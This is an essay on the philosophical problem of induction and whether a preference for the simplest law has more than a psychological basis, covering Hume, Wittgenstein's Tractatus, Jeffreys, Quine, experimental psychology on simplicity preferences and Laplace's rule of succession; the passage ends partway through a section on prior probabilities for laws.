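# Can simplicity justify induction?

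## The problem of induction and the appeal to the simplest law

Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, where the evidence does not logically guarantee the conclusion. A botanist who expects a mustard seed to produce yellow flowers makes such an inference, and so does a navigator who trusts an almanac for next month's position of Mars. These inferences usually rely on a hypothesis, which is a law, curve or rule that fits the observed cases and predicts unobserved ones. Many hypotheses fit any given set of observations, and people tend to choose a simple one. Occam's razor is the principle that they should do so.

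In *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1922), Wittgenstein held that this preference for the simplest law has a psychological basis but no logical one. Was he right, or is there some reason to rely on the simplest law that fits the evidence, apart from how human minds work?

### Hume's argument

The doubt behind that question goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his *Enquiry* of 1748, he began by dividing everything people can reason about into relations of ideas and matters of fact. Relations of ideas, such as the theorems of geometry, hold whatever exists in nature, and anyone who denies one falls into contradiction. Matters of fact can be denied without contradiction, so the claim that the sun will not rise tomorrow is as intelligible as the claim that it will. Hume argued that people rely on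 cause and effect to form beliefs about matters of fact beyond what they now perceive or remember. For example, a man who finds a watch on a desert island concludes that people have been there, because he takes the watch for an effect of human work.

Nobody can discover a causal connection by inspecting the cause alone. Hume argued that Adam, with perfect faculties but no experience, could not have inferred from water's fluidity and transparency that it would drown him. Someone who watches one billiard ball roll towards another can conceive of a hundred outcomes (both balls might stop dead, or the first might roll straight back), and reasoning without experience gives no ground for preferring any of them. We therefore learn about causes from experience, by finding that one sort of event regularly follows another.

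Bread of a certain colour and texture has always nourished the people who ate it, so they expect the next such loaf to do the same. But their experience covers only the loaves they have already eaten. Hume asked what reasoning leads from the claim about those loaves to the claim about the next one. That reasoning needs a further premise, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Henderson (2018) calls this premise the Uniformity Principle in *The Problem of Induction*, a survey of the debate.

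Hume recognised two kinds of argument that might establish the premise that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. A demonstrative argument proves a conclusion that no one can deny without contradiction. But anyone can conceive, without contradiction, that the course of nature might change. Something that looks exactly like snow might fall from the clouds but taste of salt or burn like fire. So no demonstrative argument can establish the premise. A probable argument draws on experience. For example, one might argue that nature has been uniform so far and so will continue to be. But every argument from experience already assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, so using one to support that assumption is circular.

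Hume also observed that people become confident in a conclusion only after a long run of uniform trials. Eggs look as alike as anything does, but no one who has tasted one egg expects them all to taste the same. Hume argued that if people reasoned to the conclusion from the likeness of the cases, they could draw it from a single case as well as from a hundred, since the hundred are no different from the one.

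Philosophers disagree about how much this argument establishes. Hume did not doubt that people make these inferences, and he attributed them to custom, a kind of instinct, rather than to reasoning. Henderson separates two conclusions that readers have drawn. The first is that no chain of reasoning leads from the observed cases to the unobserved one. The second is that the inference is unjustified, which follows only if we also assume that an inference without such a chain has no justification. The commentators Don Garrett and David Owen read Hume as stopping at the psychological claim about how people reason, while most readers have taken him to go on to the sceptical one. The distinction matters because a defender of induction can accept the whole of Hume's dilemma and still deny that an inference needs such a chain to be justified.

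### From uniformity to simplicity

Granting the premise Hume found missing from inductive arguments, that the future will resemble the past, would not be enough to justify induction. The future resembles the past in some respects and not in others, and the premise does not specify which. Henderson gives the example of a person who has been under forty on every birthday so far. This regularity has had no exceptions, but it gives no reason to expect that she will be under forty on her next birthday.

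In *Turns in the Evolution of the Problem of Induction*, the philosopher of science Carl Hempel (1981) used measurements to show that inferring "all A are B" from "all examined instances of A have been B" can lead to contradictions. Suppose a physicist measures the length of a silver bar at several temperatures and plots the results. She can draw many different curves through the points. The examined values fit each of these curves, so the rule lets her conclude, for each curve, that all values fit it. These conclusions contradict each other wherever the curves differ. Nelson Goodman had produced a similar contradiction in 1955 with an invented colour word, "grue".

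A small case shows how this works. Suppose the observations are the points (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3). The line

y = x

passes through all three. So does the curve

y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3),

because at each observed value of x one of the brackets equals zero and the added term vanishes. At x = 4 the brackets are 3, 2 and 1, their product is 6, and the curve gives 10 where the line gives 4. Nor is there anything special about 10. Multiply the added term by a constant c and the prediction at x = 4 becomes 4 + 6c, which takes any value whatever for a suitable c.

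Someone who predicts 10 still accepts the Uniformity Principle, since she takes a formula that held in every observed case and extends it to the next, just as her opponent does. More data will not settle the matter. If the fourth point is (4,4), that rules out every curve with c other than zero, but multiplying in a fourth bracket, (x − 4), produces new rivals that give different values at x = 5.

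In *Theory of Probability*, Harold Jeffreys (1948), a geophysicist who also wrote on the foundations of statistics, made the general argument using a falling body. In the textbook law, distance depends on time and the square of time, and Jeffreys noted that one can add a term that is zero at every moment of observation. Infinitely many laws then agree with all past observations, and infinitely many of those will fail at the next one. Such laws can also disagree within the range of the data. Harman (1988), in *The Simplest Hypothesis*, gives the data Y = 2, 6, 8 and 18 for X = 1, 3, 4 and 9. Doubling X fits all four pairs and gives 10 at X = 5. Adding the product of (X − 1), (X − 3), (X − 4) and (X − 9) keeps the fit perfect but gives −22 at X = 5.

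A scientist chooses the simplest of these infinitely many laws, and Jeffreys thought that even this understates the preference for simplicity. Real measurements scatter, so the textbook law does not fit them exactly. Scientists may still assert it over a polynomial with as many terms as there are observations, which would fit exactly, and so give up some fit for simplicity.

Simplicity, unlike uniformity, appears to pick out one prediction. But we can ask Hume's question about simplicity too. What reason is there to think that the unobserved points lie on the simplest curve through the observed ones? The fourth point could lie at (4,10) without contradiction. Simple laws have often predicted well in the past, but anyone who relies on that for the next prediction is making another induction.

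Jeffreys agreed that deductive logic cannot justify choosing the simplest law, and he concluded that deductive logic is not the whole of reason. He rejected the view that people choose simple laws merely for convenience or economy of description. He pointed out that the compilers of the *Nautical Almanac* work laboriously from the law of gravitation when guessing would be far easier, and that sailors risk their ships on the results. He thought people choose the simplest law because it is the most likely to predict correctly. However, the sailors' trust does not by itself show that the simplest law is the most likely to do so.

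### What "simplest" can mean

Anyone who makes an argument of this kind also needs to specify which kind of simplicity they mean. Writers on the subject use the word in at least four senses, and a defence of one does not necessarily apply to the others.

A theory may be simple because it posits few things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* calls this parsimony and distinguishes it from elegance, which concerns the number and conciseness of a theory's basic principles. Parsimony usually means positing few kinds of thing. Materialism about the mind is more parsimonious than dualism in this sense because it posits one broad kind instead of two, however many individual minds there are. Parsimony and elegance often conflict. Positing Neptune, for example, added an entity but allowed astronomers to explain the irregular orbits of other planets without complicating the laws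 of motion. Parsimony does not help with the three points, since neither curve posits any entities.

The common measure of simplicity in curve fitting is the number of adjustable parameters, the constants a scientist sets using the data. The straight lines y = a + bx have two, and the cubics y = a + bx + cx² + dx³ have four. This number describes a hypothesis class rather than a single hypothesis, because y = x and its cubic rival have no adjustable parameters left once their constants are set.

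Description length, by contrast, does apply to single hypotheses. It is the number of symbols needed to state a hypothesis in a chosen language. The line y = x takes three symbols. The rival takes nineteen in the form given above, but only ten when rewritten as y = 2 + (x − 2)³. The line's description is still shorter, but the difference falls from sixteen symbols to seven even though the curve is the same.

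Finally, a hypothesis class may be simple in the sense that it is inflexible. Straight lines can fit three points only if the points lie in a row, whereas cubics can fit any four points with different x-values. Statisticians call the range of patterns that a class can fit its capacity. Capacity often, but not always, grows with the number of parameters. The waves y = sin(bx) have only one adjustable constant, but for almost any set of x-values, however large, some choice of b brings the wave as close as one likes to any chosen heights between −1 and 1 at those values. This class is therefore far less simple in this sense than the class of straight lines, even though it has fewer parameters.

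The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* distinguishes a weak reading of Occam's razor, which is to drop posits that do no explanatory work, from a strong one, which is to prefer fewer posits even when all of them do some. The weak reading is fairly uncontroversial, because the evidence doesn't support a posit that explains nothing. But following it only means saying nothing about the posit, which isn't enough to make a prediction. In the three-point case, the extra term doesn't help explain the observed data, and a cautious person might decline to assert it, but to predict 4 she has to assert that the term is absent.

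A familiar argument from probability also fails to show that y = x is more likely to be true than its rival. "A exists" is at least as probable as "A and B exist" because it claims less. But y = x doesn't claim less than its rival, since each curve fixes the value of y at every x, and at most one of them can be true.

### Prior and posterior probability

Probability may still help, because Hume's first horn leaves a gap. No demonstration can show that the next loaf will nourish, but this does not rule out a demonstration that it very probably will. The usual tool is Bayes' rule. The prior probability of a hypothesis H, written p(H), is the probability a person gives it before considering some evidence E; the posterior probability, p(H | E), is the one she gives it afterwards. The rule connects them:

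p(H | E) = p(E | H) × p(H) / p(E)

The term p(E | H), called the likelihood, is the probability of the evidence if H is true, and p(E) is the probability of the evidence averaged over all the hypotheses under consideration. If the measurements are exact, the line and its rival both give the three observed points a probability of 1, so the rule multiplies both priors by the same factor, 1/p(E). Someone who thought the line ten times as probable as its rival before seeing the data still thinks so afterward, and someone who started with the opposite odds keeps those. When two curves fit the evidence equally well, any preference between them must come from the priors.

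### Four kinds of basis

Wittgenstein's contrast between a logical and a psychological basis for preferring simplicity is too coarse for the discussion below, because "basis" could mean any of four things.

One possible justification is a logical or a priori reason to think simple laws true, meaning a reason that does not depend on experience. The philosopher Richard Swinburne claims to have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that it is "an ultimate a priori epistemic principle that simplicity is evidence for truth". A person can reject this principle without violating deductive logic, and by calling it "ultimate", Swinburne concedes that he does not derive it from anything deeper. In Bayesian terms, accepting the principle means giving simpler laws higher prior probabilities.

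Someone might instead defend the preference for simplicity as a means to an aim of inquiry. A scientist can adopt a simple theory as a working theory without believing it. She then needs to explain what she gains, perhaps better predictions or fewer changes of mind on the way to the truth, but she need not hold that the world is simple. Henderson describes replies to Hume along these lines as offering a weaker kind of justification. Their defenders concede that people may have no reason to think the conclusion of an induction is true, but argue that inductive methods still serve the ends of someone who wants knowledge.

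The basis for preferring simpler laws could also lie in the subject studied. Francis Crick, one of the discoverers of the structure of DNA, thought Occam's razor useful in physics but dangerous in biology, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues more generally that whether parsimony is reasonable depends on facts about the subject, and that what makes it reasonable in one field may be unrelated to what makes it reasonable in another. On this view, a physicist who draws a smooth curve through the lengths of a silver bar relies on what she already knows about metals, though Hume would ask how she knows it.

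The remaining candidate is a fact about human minds. It would explain why people choose simple laws without showing that they ought to. It is compatible with the other three, because people may have both a natural taste for simplicity and good reasons for it. Wittgenstein's critics have to contest the word "only" in his remark that the process has "only" a psychological foundation. Jeffreys replied to the appeal to psychology that nobody could know deductive logic without a human mind either. If he is right, showing that a way of reasoning comes from human psychology does not by itself count against it.

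## The view that the preference for simplicity is only psychological

Hume explained why people make inductions, even though he denied that any argument supports them. After presenting his sceptical argument in the *Enquiry*, he imagined a person with excellent powers of reasoning but no experience. At first, this person would see one event follow another and infer nothing from it. After seeing similar events regularly occur together, he would expect the second whenever the first appeared, though he would have learned no argument that connects them. Hume concluded that custom produces this expectation. By custom he meant the tendency, after repeating an act or a thought, to repeat it again without reasoning.

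Habit takes repetition to form, which explains why people need to try many eggs before they trust the next one. Habit also explains how animals can learn. Hume's example was an old greyhound that leaves the tiring part of the chase to younger dogs and waits where the hare will double back. The greyhound learns to do this without proving that nature is uniform. Hume thought people were lucky to depend on instinct here rather than on reasoning, which is slow, often goes wrong and hardly operates in infancy.

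But custom alone does not produce a preference for simplicity. Someone who has seen the points (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3) has seen three instances of y = x, but also three instances of y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). Repetition supports both habits equally. He will expect y to be 4 when x is 4 only if his mind already groups the cases under the first equation rather than the second. Wittgenstein's description of induction makes this choice explicit.

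### The remarks in the *Tractatus*

In remark 6.363 of the *Tractatus*, Wittgenstein describes induction as adopting the simplest law that agrees with our experience. In remark 6.3631, he adds that this process has "no logical foundation but only a psychological one" (English text published by the Wittgenstein Project), and that there are no grounds for believing that the simplest course of events will happen. He applies this to the sunrise, saying that it is a hypothesis that the sun will rise tomorrow, so we do not know that it will.

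In remark 6.3631, Wittgenstein first claims that induction has no logical foundation, which leaves room for a foundation of some other kind. He then makes the much stronger claim that there are no grounds for believing its conclusions. He introduces this second claim with the words "It is clear", but it follows from the first only if every ground must be a logical one. His reasons for thinking so come from earlier in the book.

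In the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, Wittgenstein holds that a proposition describes the world only if it could be true and could also be false. The propositions of logic are tautologies. For example, "Either it is raining or it is not" is true whatever the weather, so it gives no information about the weather. In the remarks under 6.3, Wittgenstein applies this test to the "law of induction". The law could be false, so it is not a law of logic, and he concludes that nobody can know it a priori either.

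He also held that every proposition is built from elementary propositions, each of which states one possible fact, and that no elementary proposition follows from or contradicts another. Simões (2021), in *Scientific Representation, Causality and Induction in Ludwig Wittgenstein's Tractatus*, traces Wittgenstein's rejection of causal inference to this independence. If elementary propositions are independent, nobody can deduce the existence of one situation from that of an entirely different one, or deduce the future from the present.

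Suppose that "the sun rises on Monday" is an elementary proposition, and likewise for Tuesday and Wednesday. (The sun's rising is really far too complicated to be an elementary fact.) The three propositions can be true or false in eight combinations, all of them logically possible. Once we have seen the sun rise on Monday and Tuesday, two combinations remain, one in which it rises on Wednesday and one in which it does not. A law that the sun rises every day would imply that it rises on Wednesday, but for these three days the law is just the claim that the sun rises on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, so anyone who accepts the law has already accepted the prediction.

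Hume's argument left open the possibility that logic might show a prediction to be probable, even if it could not show it to be true. The *Tractatus* contains a definition of probability that rules this out. Cuffaro, in *Wittgenstein on Prior Probabilities*, explains it with truth tables, which list every combination of true and false in a separate row. To find the probability that a proposition r gives to a proposition s, count the rows in which r is true, and then count how many of those rows also make s true:

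P(s | r) = (rows where r and s are both true) / (rows where r is true)

In the sunrise example, the evidence from Monday and Tuesday is true in two rows, and the sun rises on Wednesday in one of them, so the probability of a sunrise on Wednesday is 1/2. After n sunrises the table has 2ⁿ⁺¹ rows, but the evidence is still true in only two: one where the sun rises again, which is the simplest continuation, and one where it doesn't. The next sunrise therefore has the same probability after a million sunrises as after none.

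Someone could avoid this result by giving more weight to the rows with regular patterns, but nothing in the truth table requires those weights. They assume that regular worlds are more likely, and that assumption could be false, so by the standard of the *Tractatus* it is not part of logic.

Wittgenstein thought people could make ordinary judgements of probability, such as that a ball drawn from an urn with equal numbers of white and black balls is as likely to be white as black. He said that such judgements depend on everything the speaker knows, including laws of nature assumed as hypotheses. Cuffaro uses this to answer Max Black, who objected that Wittgenstein's definition of probability is useless because nobody can analyse ordinary propositions into elementary ones. If we assume the law that every ball drawn is white or black and never both, we can calculate a probability of 1/2 for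 white without further analysis. This may answer Black, but it does not help justify induction, because the calculation assumes the laws and so cannot support them.

G. H. von Wright objected that observed frequencies alone would then lead people to the laws. Cuffaro replies that frequencies are not enough. If a die landed on one every time, people would not accept a special law for that die. They would cut it open to look for a shifted centre of gravity, because so much earlier experience counts against such a law. This reply believably describes scientists as judging a new law partly by how well it fits the laws they already accept. But Cuffaro concedes that Wittgenstein never said how much evidence a law needs.

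Attacking the claim that elementary propositions are independent instead would not help a critic justify induction. Wittgenstein says in remark 6.3751 that it is logically impossible for two colours to be in one place in the visual field. Elementary propositions are supposed never to contradict each other, so "this spot is red" cannot be elementary, and Wittgenstein gave no example of a proposition that was. In 1929 he gave up the requirement of independence. Without it, a spot's being red now excludes its being green now, but still leaves open what colour it will be tomorrow. Similarly, a value of 4 at x = 4 excludes a value of 10 there, but the observed value at x = 3 excludes neither. Wittgenstein's conclusion needs only the assumption that the observed facts are compatible with any facts about unobserved cases, and Hume had argued for that without any theory of elementary propositions.

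### What Wittgenstein meant by "psychological"

Simões reads Wittgenstein as reaching Hume's conclusion from a different starting point. Hume began with the mind and explained the belief in causal connections by habit, while Wittgenstein began with the nature of propositions and concluded that there are no such connections. On this reading, "psychological" refers to whatever mental process makes people expect the sun to rise, and the *Tractatus* contains no theory of that process.

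Venturinha, in *Wittgenstein's Philosophy of Science in the Tractatus*, connects the word "psychological" to a distinction between believing and knowing. Wittgenstein wrote that we do not believe a priori in a law of conservation, but know a priori that a certain logical form is possible. He also described the theory of knowledge as the philosophy of psychology. Venturinha takes this to mean that people only believe in a law of induction and do not know it. If he is right, the remark is a milder criticism than it looks, because calling induction psychological would mean that it belongs with the study of belief and not with logic, and some beliefs are more reasonable than others.

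Wittgenstein thought the law of causality was something like a convention, a rule that scientists adopt for describing the world. He called it the form of a law, and compared a system of mechanics to a mesh laid over a white surface with irregular black spots. The mesh can be square or triangular, and the choice gives no information about the spots. But Constantine Sandis and Chon Tejedor, whose work Simões discusses, argue that the uniformity of nature is not a rule of this kind. Someone who has only ever seen white swans and then meets a black one may call it a swan or not, and no principle of uniformity determines which. So induction cannot count as a convention for using signs.

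The comparison with the mesh also shows that Wittgenstein did not regard simplicity as merely a matter of taste. He wrote that we learn something about the world from the fact that one system of mechanics describes it more simply than another. However, this tells us only about the facts that the system describes. A mesh that fits the visible part of a surface neatly may fit the hidden part badly. Wittgenstein accepted a principle he called Occam's razor, but his version is a rule about notation, according to which an unnecessary sign has no meaning. It does not determine which of two meaningful laws to believe.

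### Quine's evolutionary account

The American philosopher W. V. Quine treated the psychological basis of induction as a subject for science. In his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds", he argued that if an animal is rewarded for responding to a red circle, and then responds to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle, it must already treat the circle as more like the ellipse. If everything seemed equally similar to everything else, nothing would count as a repetition and no habit could form. Quine concluded that learning depends on standards of similarity, some of which must be innate. These standards explain why repetition strengthens one habit and not its rivals, which Hume's account of custom did not explain.

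Quine suggested that natural selection explains why these innate standards so often lead to true predictions. If the standards are inherited and vary between individuals, animals that group poisonous berries with nourishing ones will tend to die before they reproduce. The survivors will tend to have standards that match the differences that matter to them.

Quine's essay is mainly about similarity, and an innate sense of similarity is not the same as a preference for simple laws. But the two are close in the three-point case, where the person predicts 4 because the line seems to her to continue in the same way. Quine addressed simplicity itself in "On Simple Theories of a Complex World" (1963), suggesting that simple laws may look more successful than they are. People notice simple patterns more easily. Scientists may also treat a small departure from a simple law as a reason to refine it,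 but count a similar departure from a complicated law as a refutation. To that extent, the good record of simple laws would come from how people count successes and failures.

The evolutionary account gives people some reason to trust their expectations about food, predators and falling rocks, if they already accept the biology. It gives much less reason to trust a preference among laws of physics, because no ancestor's survival depended on predicting the length of a silver bar. Quine pointed out that colour is prominent in our innate sense of similarity but matters little in fundamental physics. He thought that people correct their standards of similarity as science develops. For example, biologists now group whales with cows rather than sharks. These corrections are also inductions, so they cannot show that induction is reliable.

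Selection might also favour simplicity for reasons that have nothing to do with truth. A simple rule takes less time to apply and less memory to store, and an animal that decides quickly may do better than one that decides accurately but late. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) makes a similar distinction about artificial intelligence, where some arguments for simplicity arose from the need to limit computation and not from a claim that simpler models are more likely to be true. If the human preference arose this way, it survived because brains have limited time and memory.

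An obvious objection to Quine is that his account is circular. Biologists reached the theory of natural selection by induction, so he uses induction to explain why induction works. Quine said this did not impress him, because he regarded philosophy as continuous with science and denied that science could be justified from any position outside it. He liked Otto Neurath's comparison of scientists to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea. For Quine, the question is how people, as science describes them, predict better than chance in the world that science describes. Natural selection answers part of that question, and there is nothing wrong with using science to answer it.

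The evolutionary explanation does not answer Hume's question, though. Imagine two populations whose innate standards have led to the same predictions up to today but diverge tomorrow. One population continues a straight line, and the other continues a curve that has matched the line so far. Because their predictions have always agreed, selection has had no opportunity to favour either population, and their records of survival are equally good. Anyone who thinks this record supports the straight line for tomorrow has already decided which continuation to trust. Some philosophers, including P. F. Strawson, would reply that Hume's demand for a general justification is a mistake, but that reply does not depend on evolution.

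### Experiments on learning

Hume, Wittgenstein and Quine based their claims about how people reason on common observation. Psychologists have since tested whether people prefer simple hypotheses, and their results are more mixed than Wittgenstein's remark suggests.

In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman (2000) asked people to learn invented species of amoeba. The amoebas differed in three or four features, such as the size or shape of the nucleus, and each feature had two values. Subjects saw every possible amoeba on a screen for 10 to 20 seconds, sorted into members and non-members of the species. They then saw the amoebas one at a time and classified them. Feldman tested 215 people in six groups on 41 logically distinct types of category.

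He measured the complexity of a category by the number of times its shortest definition mentions a feature. "Small and round, or small and not round" reduces to "small", so its complexity is 1. "Small and round, or large and not round" cannot be shortened using only "and", "or" and "not", so its complexity is 4. Subjects made more mistakes as complexity rose. They did better when the smaller of the two sets was labelled as the species, and these two factors together accounted for about half of the variation in performance. In 1961 Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had ranked six types of category by how hard people found them. The shortest definitions of the six have lengths 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which matches their order of difficulty.

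However, Feldman's subjects were not making inductions in the sense at issue here, because they had seen every amoeba before the test. The experiment shows that people learn and remember simple rules more easily, which might well lead them to expect unobserved cases to follow simple rules, but it does not show that they do. Feldman's review of this research, *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, proposes that people do infer the simplest category consistent with their examples. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, asked how far Feldman's experimental result extends beyond logical categories of this kind. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, tested a wide range of categories that varied along two dimensions, including very irregular ones, and found that description length accounted well for people's performance.

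Experiments in which people learn a relation between two quantities come closer to curve fitting. *Structure learning and the Occam's razor principle* reviews research in which people learned straight-line relations faster than curves that rise and fall. It also reports an experiment in which the relation changed without warning. When the true relation was constant, a constant function matched the participants' behaviour best, even though a sloping line or a quadratic curve can imitate a constant. But the researchers used a statistical method that penalises flexible functions, so part of this preference may come from the analysis.

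### Experiments on explanation

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked people to choose between a simple and a complex explanation. Participants played a doctor on a planet with 750 aliens, one of whom had two symptoms. The alien could have a single disease that explained both symptoms, or two other diseases that each explained one. In the first experiment, with 48 students, 96% of those who were not told how common the diseases were chose the single disease. Many justified the choice by saying that one disease is more likely than two. That is reasonable if all three diseases are about equally common, so this result does not yet show a preference for simplicity itself.

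Lombrozo therefore told another 144 students, in eight groups, how many aliens had each disease, and varied the numbers between groups. One group learned that 50 of the 750 aliens had the disease that caused both symptoms, while 268 and 280 had the other two diseases. If those two diseases occur independently, about 268 × 280 / 750 = 100 aliens have both, so the complex explanation is twice as probable as the simple one. Across all the groups, 71% of the students chose the simple explanation. Fewer chose it as it became less probable, but over a third still did when the complex explanation was ten times as probable.

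As a group, the students behaved as if the simple explanation had started with odds of about four to one in its favour (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). On this estimate, two diseases had to be more than four times as probable as one disease before most students would choose them. Inability to do the arithmetic does not explain this well, because most of the students solved a separate problem that required multiplying probabilities, and those who did were hardly more likely than the rest to choose the complex explanation. In a third experiment, people who accepted a simple but improbable explanation then overestimated how common its cause was.

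People set this preference aside and chose the complex explanation when Lombrozo made it unmistakable that it was more probable. David Lagnado had earlier found a similar result with 20 computer science students, who followed the probabilities when he stated them outright. People seem to rely on simplicity only when they lack clear information about probabilities.

In other settings people lean towards complex explanations. Sneezing together with a stomach ache might be due to a cold, or to an allergy combined with a stomach virus. The cold is the simpler diagnosis, but the combination explains the symptoms better. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, proposed that people treat simplicity as a sign that an explanation is probable before the evidence is considered, and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence. They tested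 this with invented diseases of elves and other creatures on 80 people recruited online, nine of whom they excluded for failing attention checks. Participants answered on a scale from −5, for one disease, to 5, for two. One group judged whether a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have the one disease or the two, and gave an average answer of −2.19. Another group judged whether an elf with the one disease or an elf with the two was more likely to develop both symptoms, and gave an average answer of 1.41. Neither group had received any figures that would support its answer.

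If this is right, the preference for simplicity should weaken when causes produce their effects only some of the time, because fit is then uncertain. Johnson and colleagues found this in a second study. When each disease always caused its symptoms, the average answer was 3.81 points towards the simple explanation, which closely replicates Lombrozo's first experiment. When the two separate diseases caused their symptoms 70% of the time, the average fell to 2.48, even though the researchers had chosen the numbers so that both explanations still fitted the symptoms equally well. In further studies, they found a stronger preference for simplicity about physical systems than about social ones.

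The preference for simplicity also depends on how the causes combine. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports a study of 544 adults, who strongly preferred one cause to two when there were two independent effects to explain. The preference was modest when the alternative was two causes that together produced a single effect, and it reversed under a third causal structure.

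The evidence conflicts for curves, the case closest to Wittgenstein's remark. Johnson and colleagues describe earlier work in which people fitting a curve to a scatter of points tended to choose one more complex than statistical theory recommends. People believed that the complex curves passed closer to the points even when they did not. So people do not always assume the simplest law that fits. They may learn straight lines quickly but still choose a curve with too many bends from a set.

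### Human choices compared with an ideal reasoner

Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, designed a task in which they could calculate how much weight people ought to give to simplicity, which none of these experiments measured. Participants saw ten dots and two shapes, such as a line and a single point, and had to decide which shape the dots had come from, as if the dots were seeds scattered by a flower in one of two flower beds. A computer had picked one of the shapes with equal probability, picked a random place on it, and scattered the dots around that place. An ideal Bayesian reasoner who knows this will penalise the more flexible shape, in this example the line, because dots scattered around most places on it would have landed somewhere else.

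The researchers separated four ways in which a shape can be complex and estimated how strongly 202 participants penalised each. A score of 1 is the ideal penalty, and a score of 0 means the participant considered only which shape was closer. They then gave 201 new participants the same displays but asked them to choose the shape closest to the centre of the dots. In this version, any penalty for complexity leads to mistakes.

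| What makes the shape complex | Score when asked which shape produced the dots | Score when asked which shape was closest |
|---|---|---|
| It has more dimensions (a line and not a point) | 4.66 | 2.29 |
| The best-fitting place is at its edge | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| It is longer | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| It curves near the best-fitting place | 2.21 | 2.27 |

People thus penalised complexity in all four respects, but often by the wrong amount. They penalised an extra dimension more than four times as heavily as they should have, and largely ignored length. They also penalised complexity when the instructions gave them no reason to. Artificial neural networks trained to pick the closest shape showed almost no such preference. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the networks had extensive training on the correct answers, while the people had instructions and a short practice session.

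The published reviews of *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* raise two doubts about its results for people. The study used only four pairs of shapes, and one referee questioned whether sensitivity to the four features studied amounts to a preference for simpler shapes. Piasini and colleagues replied that two of the features vary from trial to trial even with the same shapes, and that participants favoured the simpler shape when both were equally far from the dots. Their reply answers the second doubt fairly well, but the first will remain until someone repeats the experiment with other shapes.

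### Whether a psychological basis excludes a justification

These experiments support part of what Wittgenstein said. People prefer simplicity, and this preference can outweigh the stated probabilities and persist where it does harm. But he also said that the preference has only a psychological basis, and an experiment on people could not establish that. Psychologists can study why people find some steps in arithmetic obvious, but no discovery about children or brains would make the arithmetic doubtful. Jeffreys made the same point about deductive logic.

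The origin of a belief sometimes counts against it. If people would prefer simple laws whether or not such laws predicted well, perhaps because simple laws are easier to remember, then the preference is no evidence that simple laws predict well. Someone who had trusted simplicity only because it felt right should then trust it less, though there might be other reasons to trust it. *Coping with Inductive Risk*, which expresses doubt about Occam's razor, quotes a claim from research on artificial intelligence that the "human tendency to regard the simpler as the more trustworthy" has a qualified justification. Whether that claim is correct depends on the argument for it, not on how people acquired the tendency.

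Piasini and colleagues set two tasks, and their participants brought much the same preference for simplicity to both. In one task, they had to say which shape had produced the dots, and those whose penalties for extra dimensions or curvature were closer to the ideal tended to give more correct answers. In the other, they had to say which shape was closest to the dots, and the same preference made them less accurate. The preference was justified in one task but not in the other because of how the dots had been produced and what the participants were asked. The researchers knew how the dots were produced because they had written the program. A scientist who draws a line through three measurements has no such knowledge of the process that produced them, so she needs some other reason to give the simpler law a higher probability.

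## The view that simple laws are more probable before any evidence

Harold Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch thought that scientists must give simple laws a higher probability before seeing the evidence, because otherwise no realistic amount of evidence could make a general law probable. They wrote three papers on probability and scientific inference between 1919 and 1923, and Jeffreys reused their ideas in his book *Scientific Inference*, according to MacTutor's *Harold Jeffreys on Logic and Scientific Inference*. They were trying to solve a problem that arose from the work of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace.

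### Laplace's assumption

Suppose there are 1,000,000 cases, and someone examines 1,000 of them at random and finds that every one is favourable (every swan is white, say). How probable is it that all 1,000,000 are? Laplace's method assumes that before anyone looks, each possible total of favourable cases, from none to all, is equally probable. If the population has N members and the first n are all favourable, Bayes' rule then gives

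p(all N are favourable) = (n + 1) / (N + 1)

With these numbers, the probability that the law is true is 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.001. The observer would have to examine half the population before the law was as likely to be true as false. A law of physics covers indefinitely many cases, and as N grows without limit, the probability approaches zero, however many cases she has examined.

On the same assumption, the probability that the next case will be favourable is much higher, at (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 1,001/1,002. Broad (1928), in *The Principles of Problematic Induction*, called an inference to a general law "nomic generalization" and an inference to the next case "eduction". On Laplace's assumption, an observer can be almost certain that the next case will be favourable and also that the law is false. The near-certainty about the next case doesn't extend to long runs of cases, which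 limits its use even if people mostly need predictions rather than laws. An almanac contains predictions of a great many positions, and the probability that the next 1,000 cases will all be favourable is only 1,001/2,001, about a half.

Laplace's assumption already favours regular worlds, although it still leaves a universal law improbable. The *Tractatus* treats every combination of facts as equally probable, so a run of sunrises makes no difference to the probability of the next one. Laplace instead gave equal probability to each possible total of favourable cases. In a population of a million, only one arrangement makes every case favourable, while a million arrangements contain exactly one exception. The single uniform arrangement therefore gets as much prior probability as those million arrangements share between them.

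Wrinch and Jeffreys rejected Laplace's definition of probability, on which the method relied. Laplace defined probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of possible ones, provided that the cases are "equally possible". They objected that possibility has no degrees, since a proposition is either possible or impossible given the data. They instead took probability as a basic notion that needs no definition. Once probability no longer means counting cases, we don't have to give every total the same prior.

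### The remedy

The remedy is to give the law itself a prior that does not shrink as the population grows. Suppose the observer gives "all are favourable" a prior of 1/10 and spreads the other 9/10 evenly over the remaining totals. If the law is true, she was certain to find 1,000 favourable cases in a row. If it is false, the probability of that run was about 1/1,002. The evidence therefore multiplies the odds on the law by about 1,002, raising them from 1:9 to about 111:1, a probability of about 0.99. Even a prior of 1/1,000 would have risen to about a half.

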